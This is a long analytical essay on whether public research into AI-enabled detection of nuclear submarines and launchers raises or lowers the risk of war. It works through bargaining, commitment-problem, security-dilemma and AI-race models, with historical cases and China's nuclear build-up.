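Full disclosure removes the risk, since B then offers 0.6 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one, and both accept. A weak A still has good reason to prevent disclosure, because a cautious B that didn't know A's strength would offer it 0.6 instead of 0.3.

Suppose B starts at q = 0.65. It plays safe, so there is no risk of war. Then an outside expert publishes an honest but fallible study of A's missiles, which is equally likely to lower B's estimate to 0.5 or raise it to 0.8. (The average must stay at 0.65, because B can't expect in advance that the study will move its estimate in a particular direction.) At 0.8 B still plays safe. At 0.5 it gambles, and half the time A turns out to be strong and war follows. Publication therefore raises the risk of war from zero to 25 per cent. Reading the study still benefits B, whose average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.425, but A's falls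 from 0.6 to 0.525.

A similar study can also make war much less likely. If B starts at 0.5 and is already gambling, a study that moves B to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance cuts the risk of war from 50 to 15 per cent. In this example, an honest study cannot raise the risk if B is already gambling. If B is playing safe, the risk is already zero, so a study cannot lower it. Nuclear deterrence today looks more like the case where B plays safe. Governments mostly assume that enough of a rival's missiles would survive, and they act cautiously without knowing exactly how many.

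The direction of a study's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose that a study never describes a strong A as weak but describes 60 per cent of weak As as strong, and that B initially puts the probability that A is strong at 0.5. If B reads that A is strong, its estimate rises to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and it makes an offer that even a strong A would accept. If B reads that A is weak, it can be certain that this is true, so it makes the low offer, which a weak A accepts. The risk of war falls from 50 per cent to zero, although the study is often wrong. The dangerous error is to report that well-hidden weapons are easy to find. Reporting that vulnerable weapons are well hidden is safer in its effect on B, but it could leave A without a warning that it needed.

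*Conflict prevention by Bayesian persuasion* (Hennigs, 2021) shows that a mediator can lower the probability of war by gathering evidence about each side's strength and committing in advance to pass it to the opponent. By contrast, nobody coordinates what independent researchers study, and a finding that submarines will soon be detectable attracts more attention than a finding that they won't.

The damage that a nuclear war would do provides some protection. If the damage to each side were 0.4 instead of 0.1, B would gamble only if it put the probability that A was strong below about 27 per cent, and the study that moved that probability to 50 per cent would not change B's decision. But much of the damage that B expects comes from A's retaliation. A study that convinces B it can find A's missiles also leads B to expect less damage, so the protection is weakest in the case that people worry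 about.

### States that keep each other guessing

In these examples A's strength was fixed before the bargaining began. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) instead model two states that start with no private information, choose how much to invest in military capacity, and then bargain. Across a large class of models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

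This can happen with the earlier numbers. Suppose A can make itself strong by secretly spending 0.1 on better hiding places. If B were sure that A had spent the money, it would offer 0.6, and A would have done better to save it. If B were sure that A hadn't, it would offer 0.3, and A would have done better to spend. In the stable outcome, A spends with probability 0.6 and B makes the low offer one time in three, so a strong A receives the low offer and goes to war 20 per cent of the time. If outsiders could reliably reveal what A had done, A would always spend, so there would be more arms but no war.

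A state that benefits from uncertainty can also restore it after a disclosure. If an article shows how satellites detect launchers under one kind of netting, the state that owns them has a reason to secretly try another kind. Published research may therefore reduce uncertainty only briefly.

Governments may not know their own strength. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that can pay to learn its strength in private, such as by holding secret exercises or weapons tests. War is most likely when learning is moderately expensive. If learning is too expensive, the state doesn't do it, and the two sides settle without either knowing the state's strength. If it is cheap, the rival making the offer can assume that the state knows its own strength. When the expense is moderate, the rival can't tell whether the state has learned its strength, and may make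 an offer suited to an informed opponent that an uninformed one rejects.

Open research on detection makes it cheaper for a government to check how easily its own submarines and launchers can be found. This model implies that a fall in that cost from very high to moderate could raise the risk of war, and that only a further fall would lower it again. When the uncertainty is about who would win, rather than about how much a state minds fighting, the model also supports the common view that more uncertainty leads to more war.

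*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) examines a crisis in which both sides escalate until one concedes or a disaster hits both. Each side is unsure how much winning would be worth to it. If both come to judge their own stakes more accurately, with neither becoming more optimistic on average, peace becomes more likely. A side that learns it cares more than it thought will hold out longer, while one that learns it cares less will concede earlier. The second effect is stronger because one concession ends the crisis. A small gain in accuracy on only one side helps half as much if the two sides start out alike, and can make peace less likely if they start out unequal.

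Their result is about stakes, not weapons, so it supports open analysis of AI only by analogy. The finding about unequal starting points is still a useful warning, because a government with better secret data and more engineers will learn more from the same public article.

### The case for openness

The argument for publishing holds only if rivals misjudge the nuclear balance, their misjudgement could cause war, outside analysts can correct it, and governments will believe the analysts.

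Misjudgement is likely when a technology is new. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early periods of hype and later "trust gaps", when a technology works better than its users believe. *Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev, 2025) gives three reasons why states disagree about new weapons: testing them is difficult and partly a matter of luck, armies develop different tactics for using them, and military services slant their assessments to protect their budgets. Before 1940, for example, French officers knew that German thinking about tanks was changing but still expected tanks to move slowly enough for France to mobilise.

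Secret evidence doesn't guarantee good judgement. A sceptic can reply that outsiders exaggerate how confused governments are, since governments have spies and satellites, and a sensible government already allows for what it doesn't know. Fearon similarly argues that leaders should understand that their own estimates are suspect, because they haven't seen the other side's secrets. But the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, even after aircraft had collected radioactive samples. Other officials had to show them further intelligence before they accepted it.

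It is harder to show that misjudgement leads to war, because governments are always uncertain about each other and are usually at peace. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war with them is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. This objection is serious for a historian trying to explain one war, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to publish, who only needs to know whether publication changes the odds of war.

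Tchaouchev provides some evidence that information changes the odds of war. In 1453 Ottoman cannon broke through the walls of Constantinople, the most sophisticated fortifications in Europe, when many Europeans still thought their own walls were safe. Detailed news of the siege reached nearby places first. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463 and used transport costs to measure how exposed each region was to the news. Regions one standard deviation closer to Constantinople by this measure had about one fewer siege in the following decade. The difference was largest just after 1453 and faded as the news spread.

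The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging. Sieges became rarer because defenders were more willing to surrender once they knew their walls would fall, and a nuclear state may not give in so easily. Those defenders had also learned of a battle that showed the cannon worked, while published studies of disarming nuclear strikes would have to persuade states without any such demonstration.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that outsiders can correct a government's errors. In 1904 most European observers shared Russia's low opinion of Japan. Britain, the main exception, knew more because it was Japan's ally. Today's outsiders don't see the secret evidence either, and they contradict one another, as Pimpale and Winter-Levy do about disarming strikes. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts generally don't know nuclear deterrence and that nuclear experts aren't always up to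 date on AI, so either group can make mistakes that the other would catch. A foreign government may see this literature as much like the noisy study that moved B from caution to gambling.

The best reply is that outsiders don't have to judge the whole balance. Sanchez's estimates rule out certain sensors by wide margins, using physics that is the same for everyone. An independent researcher also has no fleet budget to defend, though researchers at AI companies and think tanks have other interests. These points support publishing analyses of a technology's limits much more than they support publishing verdicts on who would win a nuclear war.

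Governments also have to believe what they read. In an earlier account of the mediation model, Hennigs (2019) notes that parties who can't believe a mediator don't change their behaviour. Fearon's result applies to announcements that the listener can't check. By his reasoning, Beijing should ignore an American's unsupported assurance that Chinese submarines are safe, because an American who wanted to deceive China would write the same thing. A Chinese physicist can redo a calculation of how quickly a submarine's magnetic signature fades, no matter who published it, but can't check a claim about how well the American navy's secret software processes sonar.

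### Improvements that a rival cannot see

Governments can count missiles, aircraft and submarines, if imperfectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count and that existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI has changed the balance, and both sides could enter a war expecting to do well. A secret cyberattack could have the same effect, since the victim might enter a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised.

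In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy distinguished uses of AI that need new equipment from uses that don't. Rivals can see a country filling the sea with sensors or building a large missile defence, and they probably have time to respond. If the United States uses AI to get more out of the pictures and signals it already collects, rivals may not know anything has changed.

In the launcher example, finding a truck within ten minutes instead of thirty cut the number of warheads needed by a factor of nine. If the satellites were already taking pictures often enough and human analysts were causing the delay, software alone could produce that improvement, with no visible change in orbit, at a shipyard or on a test range. An AI breakthrough is unlikely to leave evidence comparable to that of the Soviet bomb test, which the Modern War Institute cites as a contrast. American and British aircraft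 detected that test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters.

The defender may miss a real improvement in the attacker's capabilities and stand firm in a crisis where it would have compromised had it known. Or it may imagine an improvement that hasn't happened and needlessly disperse its launchers or put its missiles on higher alert. Seeing no new construction doesn't reassure it, because a software breakthrough wouldn't require any. The attacker doesn't know the defender's hidden countermeasures, so each side has only part of the information needed to judge whether an attack would succeed.

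Public analysis can resolve only some of this uncertainty. Outsiders can estimate what a given algorithm could do with a given set of sensors, but they can't tell whether a government has built it. The estimate is still useful if it shows that a disarming strike would also need equipment that everyone can see, such as MacDonald's radar satellites, because a worried government could then count the satellites. If it shows that better software alone would be enough, that government would have nothing to watch for and good reason to assume that its rival has the software.

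According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome countermeasures. They reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

Secrecy can also lead to war before a crisis begins, if a government fears what its rival may be building. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) find that peace prevails when military investment is fully visible, because the threat of preventive war deters states from trying to shift the balance. When investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the new capability only once it is complete. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

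## Commitment problems: how news of a future vulnerability can provoke war

In the earlier examples, full disclosure prevented war because it let each side work out an offer that the other would accept. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that disclosure does not remove the risk of war when power is about to shift. A state that expects to become much weaker may attack even if neither side is mistaken about anything. An accurate warning could therefore start a war that would not have happened without it.

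### A promise that nobody can enforce

A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against a declining rival, even though both would like such a deal. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state became dominant. This is a commitment problem, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. The rising state can make concessions now, but the most it can offer is everything currently in dispute, and even that may not be enough if the coming shift in power is large and fast.

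Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, where each "day" may last several years. If the declining state fights today, it wins with probability 0.8. The winner keeps the prize in both periods, and each war lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.1. War today is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state.

If the state stays at peace, its rival can give it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will offer just enough to stop the state from fighting. That is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if the state's chance of winning is still 0.8, but only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if AI has exposed its submarines and launchers and its chance has fallen to 0.2. If the probability of that fall is r, the best possible peace is worth 1 + 0.7(1 − r) + 0.1r = 1.7 − 0.6r, which is less than 1.5 whenever r is above one third.

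The state keeps the peace at r = 20 per cent, where peace is worth 1.58, but attacks at 40 per cent, where it is worth 1.46. A published analysis that raises the state's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent therefore leads it to attack, even if the rival has built nothing new. The rival can't prevent this with a better offer, because the calculation already assumes that it gives up the whole prize today.

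The threshold of one third assumes that the rival makes the final offer tomorrow and so keeps everything the two sides gain by avoiding war. If the declining state could make the final offer instead, and the rival would also lose 0.1 by fighting, the declining state would get 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow. It would then do better by fighting today only if r exceeded two thirds, and the same article would not change the outcome. The article's effect therefore depends as much on how a government expects a stronger rival to bargain as on what it expects from sensors.

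In Powell's longer version, the states go on dividing the prize forever, and war destroys a fraction d of its value. If they care enough about the future, the declining state fights whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the coming fall in its chance of winning. If war destroys a tenth of the value, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause war, but if it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. In general, war breaks out when the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

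Learning more about an opponent can even bring war closer. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions hoping to satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they learned that he wanted more than they would ever give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

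Powell also describes a separate motive for war, which is that deterring a rival indefinitely may cost a state more than trying once to remove the threat. MacDonald's finding that cheap countermeasures defeat radar satellites weakens that motive, but a study showing that a fleet would stay safe only if the state kept building new submarines would strengthen it.

### When war would be nuclear

Nuclear retaliation changes the result. If war today costs the declining state 1 instead of 0.1, fighting is worth only 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, while peace is worth 1.1 even if the state is certain to decline. If war tomorrow would be just as ruinous, and the rival could then demand everything, peace would still be worth 1 because the state would have today's prize. A state may read that its own weapons will soon be easy to find, but its rival's weapons are still hard to find. As long as the rival can retaliate,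 all-out preventive war makes no sense in this example, regardless of what analysts publish.

A smaller attack is harder to rule out. Suppose the state can sabotage the rival's AI programme, sabotage always prevents the decline, and its only drawback is a probability e that the rival answers with nuclear war. If the attack stays contained, the state gets 1.7, the same as if no decline had threatened. If it escalates, the state gets 0.6. Sabotage is therefore worth 1.7 − 1.1e, which is better than doing nothing if e is below about 0.55r. The state would accept an 11 per cent risk of nuclear war at r = 20 per cent, and a 22 per cent risk at r = 40 per cent. By raising r from 20 to 40 per cent, the article doubles the risk of nuclear war that the state will accept, even though it could not make all-out war attractive. If the damage from nuclear war were 5 instead of 1, the acceptable risks would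 be only about 2 and 5 per cent, but the article would still double them.

These figures overstate the effectiveness of sabotage, because a rival can rebuild a data centre and its engineers keep their knowledge. If sabotage in the example worked only half the time, a state at r = 40 per cent would accept a 12 per cent risk of nuclear war rather than 22 per cent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue more generally that the theory does not explain how a war removes the problem that caused it.

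### Preventive war, preemption and the fear of surprise attack

The attacks discussed so far have all been preventive, meaning the attacker acted because it feared future weakness. A preemptive attack responds to one that seems imminent. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not.

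Powell finds that first-strike advantages and shifts in power can lead to war through the same mechanism. If striking first brings an advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to take it, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Suppose attacking first adds f to a state's chance of winning, being attacked subtracts f, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. The loss from waiting is 2f, and the condition for war becomes 2f(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the condition is met once f exceeds about 0.06.

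In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how one side can strike preemptively even when neither wants war. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

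Public claims about AI could make that fear worse. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself and absorbed a weakened retaliation, and nothing if neither attacked. It strikes only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. Then it reads that AI can already find most of the rival's launchers, and expects to lose only 20 by striking first. Its threshold drops to 20 per cent. The rival has read the same article and knows that the country is more willing to strike, so it has more reason to strike first, which gives the country more to fear.

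Fearon, in the same collection, guesses that a leader who came to believe a first strike had become more likely to succeed would probably still not plan one in cold blood. Nobody can test so complicated an operation, and he sees few situations where the political gain would justify the risk. He thinks the more likely danger is mutual fear during an intense crisis or the first days of a war. If he is right, a claim that launchers are easy to find today is more dangerous than a similar forecast about submarines in 2045, and it is most dangerous when two nuclear powers are already in a confrontation.

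### Arming in secret

Powell's model takes the shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. They therefore argue that the danger comes from arming that a rival cannot see.

With the earlier numbers, suspicion alone can lead to an attack. Let r now be the probability that the rival has secretly built a system that will expose the declining state's weapons tomorrow but is no use in a war today. If the rival never built one, the state would never attack, so the rival could build safely. But a rival that always built one would always be attacked and would have wasted its money. In the stable outcome r = 1/3, which leaves the state indifferent between war and peace. If the system costs the rival 0.3 and would be worth 0.6 to it tomorrow, the state attacks half the time, and two thirds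 of those attacks hit a rival that has built nothing.

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the Iraq War. The United States invaded in 2003 without conclusive evidence that Iraq was building weapons of mass destruction, and it found no stockpiles. Software for finding launchers would be easier to hide than a weapons factory, so a state could wrongly suspect a rival of building it. By the same logic, published methods for detecting work on such software would make both secret arming and mistaken attacks less likely.

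### What leaders would have to believe about AI

Most writing about AI and preventive war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them at nearly all tasks. A state with such a system might be able to find a rival's hidden weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "transparent ocean" and the ability to locate mobile launchers among possible superweapons.

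Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, beginning with espionage and covert tampering, then moving to open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres if all else failed. In their theory, a government can expect to lose its project if any rival *believes* the risk is unacceptable, whatever the project can really do. They want every side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. They see open discussion as partly a remedy, because a government that expects sabotage may never start the race. But they also warn that rumours alone can create fear, for example if a rival seems to be fortifying its data centres.

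The historical precedents for preventive attack are less alarming than they first appear. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although the Soviet Union and China were both visibly growing stronger.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Those people assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on these assumptions, a race invites war. A state could avoid that risk only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race. An attacker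 might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. (They call this preemption, but the attacker's fear is of a stronger rival later, so it is preventive.)

Publication removes the first of those escapes, ignorance. Katzke and Futerman say the advocates' own writing, including Amodei's call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. But they adopt the advocates' assumptions for the sake of criticism and don't argue that the assumptions are true. Their conclusion would not hold for a government that doubted either of them.

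Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much less worried. In their RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The danger may therefore come from the state leading in AI as well as from a government that fears for its submarines. If the leading state reads that its rival is about to catch up, it might decide to attack while it still has the advantage.

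The RAND framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). According to the passage he quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to governments how powerful AI may become, and perhaps make an attack more likely, or mostly keep quiet and hope that its arrival turns out to be stabilising. He finds the case for informing people less conclusive than it first seems.

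Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the same fear in more detail. They stress that American AI may never give a decisive advantage, but a strong enough perception of threat could still raise the risk of extreme preventive action. A foreign government has little reason to attack unless it believes that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the government gives each of these a probability of 0.7, assuming the previous ones hold, the combined probability is 0.34, just above the one-third threshold in the example. Lowering any one of them to 0.5 reduces the combined probability to about 0.25.

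Technical articles mainly affect the first of these beliefs. The third depends on what a government thinks of American intentions, and Patell and Guest explain that reassurance is difficult because the gains from dominance might far exceed any penalty for breaking a promise, and an aggressive government might replace a restrained one. *Hedging for Better Bets* offers a more hopeful model, in which a declining state responds to a rising one with limited containment. This makes it less worthwhile for a hostile rising state to fake friendliness. Cooperative gestures then reveal enough about the rising state's intentions to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when the shift in power is large.

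According to Patell and Guest, estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND study at the low end. The lower estimate is easier to defend. A leader who orders a preventive attack has to believe that the rival's advantage is real, imminent and lasting, that the rival will abuse it, and that the attack will work without leading to nuclear war. If Fearon is right that countermeasures would preserve nuclear retaliation even against AGI, reaching AGI first would not bring the leap in power that people fear. But Mueller observes in the RAND collection that stability depends less on the technology than on what decision-makers expect from it.

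### Whether publication makes the difference

An article causes a preventive attack only if the government would not have attacked without it. Often the government will already know what the article reports. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI closely through espionage and its own analysis, so Chinese beliefs will stay fairly close to reality. If spies would have brought Beijing the same news a few months later, publication does little more than deliver it sooner.

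However, IAPS also says that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A persuasive public argument could have its largest effect on sceptics like these. But articles can also lower estimates. A government whose estimate falls from 40 to 20 per cent after reading Sanchez's work on submarine detection has lost its reason to attack.

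Early warning also gives a government time. Suppose the example has a third period, and the state is sure that its chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in that period. Attacking at once is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.3. Attacking in the second period is worth 1.5, so the state loses nothing by waiting as long as it gets at least 0.8 of the prize in the meantime. By then the forecast may have proved wrong, or the state may have found a countermeasure, and peace would be worth 1.7. A warning many years ahead is therefore a poor reason to attack this year. This argument for waiting is weaker if the only feasible attack is on an AI project that the rival is about to finish.

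Countermeasures can also cancel the effect of the warning. If an article raises r from 20 to 40 per cent but describes a defence with an even chance of working, r goes back to 20. In his chapter, Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States and Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. States can protect their AI industries too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making those industries more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Spreading out data centres would make a preventive attack less likely to succeed. But a rival may see some of these preparations as threatening and respond with its own build-up.

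A treaty could address the commitment problem by making future promises easier to check. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Researchers disagree about whether a similar treaty could work for AI. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would make verification feasible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are so closely entangled that inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets no government wants to reveal. They propose that leading states and companies design military systems to be distinguishable from civilian ones. Any such agreement would take years to negotiate, and governments are unlikely to begin without some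 public understanding of the danger.

Silence could also make the eventual shock worse. In the three-period example, a state that learns of the coming fall only in the second period must choose at once between a war worth 1.5 and a peace worth 1.1, and it attacks. A warning one period earlier would have given it time to work on decoys and quieter submarines. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that a long period of ambiguity about AI is the main danger, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because governments would share the same expectations. Her case for speed is hard to reconcile with Powell's model, in which rapid shifts are the dangerous ones, but her case for transparency doesn't depend on speed.

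Silence would be safer in two situations. In the first, a frightening article would make a government fear a decline that was never coming. In the second, the shift in power is real, but the declining state discovers it only after it is complete. By then the state is too weak to gain much by fighting, so it avoids war by accepting almost any terms its rival offers. But as Debs and Monteiro show, fear of such a surprise can itself provoke an attack.

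## Arms racing: whether published analysis speeds it up

A state that fears a rival could find and destroy its hidden weapons can build more of them instead of going to war. If the rival then builds more too, both have spent a great deal and neither is safer. Published analysis speeds up this arms race when it makes holding back look riskier. It can also slow the race if it shows states a cheap way to protect the weapons they already have.

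### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and their responses leave everyone worse off. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes the version associated with the political scientist John Herz, in which states arm because no authority stands above them to protect them and they can't be sure of each other's intentions. This can happen even when no state wants war. APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to launch a first strike, but that today's technologies and their nuclear postures have locked them into a security dilemma.

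In an arms race, each side's additions give the other a reason to add more. For example, the United States might deploy more accurate missiles, China might dig more silos to absorb them, and the United States might then build more missiles to target the silos. Other upgrades only repair a weakness in a country's own forces. If Britain fits quieter machinery to its submarines, Russia can still retaliate against Britain as before and has no new reason to build anything. It can be hard to tell a repair from the start of a race, because a silo-based missile meant for retaliation could also be used to strike first.

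### When restraint pays

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a new nuclear system. Each gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while the other builds. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is the better choice when q is above one half.

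Now suppose that published analysis convinces both states that AI will soon expose their launchers, so that holding back while the other builds would be far worse than they had thought. They value that outcome at −2 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 3q − 2(1 − q), or 5q − 2, which is better than building only when q is above 0.75. Two states that each put q at 0.6 would have held back before they read the analysis. Now both build, and each gets 1 instead of 3, although neither has become more aggressive.

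The article can have this effect even on a government that doesn't believe it. Suppose such a government had put q, the probability that its rival holds back, at 0.7. If it now thinks there is a one in three chance that the article has convinced the rival to build, q falls to about 0.47. That is below even the old threshold of one half, so the sceptical government builds too.

A reassuring study has the opposite effect. If it raised the value of holding back while the rival builds from 0 to 0.5, holding back would be the better choice whenever q was above one third. A frightening article can also help if it includes a remedy. Suppose it describes decoys that cost 0.2 and protect a state as well as the new system would. A state that buys decoys and doesn't build gets 2.8 if its rival holds back and 0.8 if the rival builds, which is better than building whenever q is above 0.2.

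This argument assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If building alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each state would build no matter what it expected the other to do, and an alarming article would not change its decision. A government that highly values damage limitation may be close to that case.

### Knowing who is ahead

Researchers have used two formal models to study whether competitors take more risks when they know each other's position. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.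 A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more runs none. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak winners, since weak teams cut the most corners. For two teams, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

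| Conditions | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), cutting corners matters more (µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but they note the exception in the bottom row. When enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more than skill, teams that know each other's positions can be safer than teams that know only their own.

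*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the highest score always wins. Two states race, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20.

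When the model includes luck, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high (above 6 in the main example, where enmity is 0.9). States compete less when they discover a wide gap, but cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are nearly level. At low decisiveness, luck has a large part in the result, so nearly level states gain little by cutting corners, and the calming effect of learning about wide gaps outweighs the added risk from near ties.

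Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two races from the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" while keeping the real number secret. The American air force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. An accurate public count would have removed much of the reason to hurry. Sputnik was different because the Soviet Union demonstrated its lead openly and the gap was small. Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they are a weak test of it.

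A wide technological gap may not reduce the danger between bitter enemies. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite that paper as finding that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

The disasters in these models are accidents caused by haste, not wars. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a government that put an AI warning system into service before testing it properly. Public analysis of hidden weapons more often describes how much a lead would be worth, and rarely reveals which state is ahead. The value of a lead corresponds to decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. In that model, when states know only their own capability, greater decisiveness always means greater risk, unless the risk is zero. A mistaken claim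 that a small lead in AI will decide everything may therefore do more harm than an accurate estimate of who leads.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says many policymakers already believe something like that claim, and it contrasts AI with earlier arms races. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, yet its fleet threatened the Royal Navy throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700. A lead is worth fairly little as long as both sides can retaliate, and studies like Sanchez's give governments a reason to believe this by showing how hard submarines are to find.

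### China's build-up

China is a natural test case because its arsenal has grown quickly while analysts have warned that new American technology could threaten it. China had some 220 weapons in 2020, according to *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023), and that year it began building silos for more than 300 missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600 warheads. SIPRI estimates 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). The two figures aren't independent, since Kristensen and Korda also wrote the SIPRI survey. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

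Kakihara (2026) sorts the explanations into four groups: protecting China's ability to retaliate, shielding a regional war, political motives and the security dilemma. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan combine the security dilemma with the need to protect retaliation. They studied Chinese-language debates for *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023) and found that strategists increasingly see American non-nuclear weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. Chinese fears of limited American nuclear use have also grown as the regional balance of conventional forces shifts and Washington develops lower-yield warheads. They found limited evidence that China's strategy had changed. In their account, China is altering its forces to make sure it can still retaliate.

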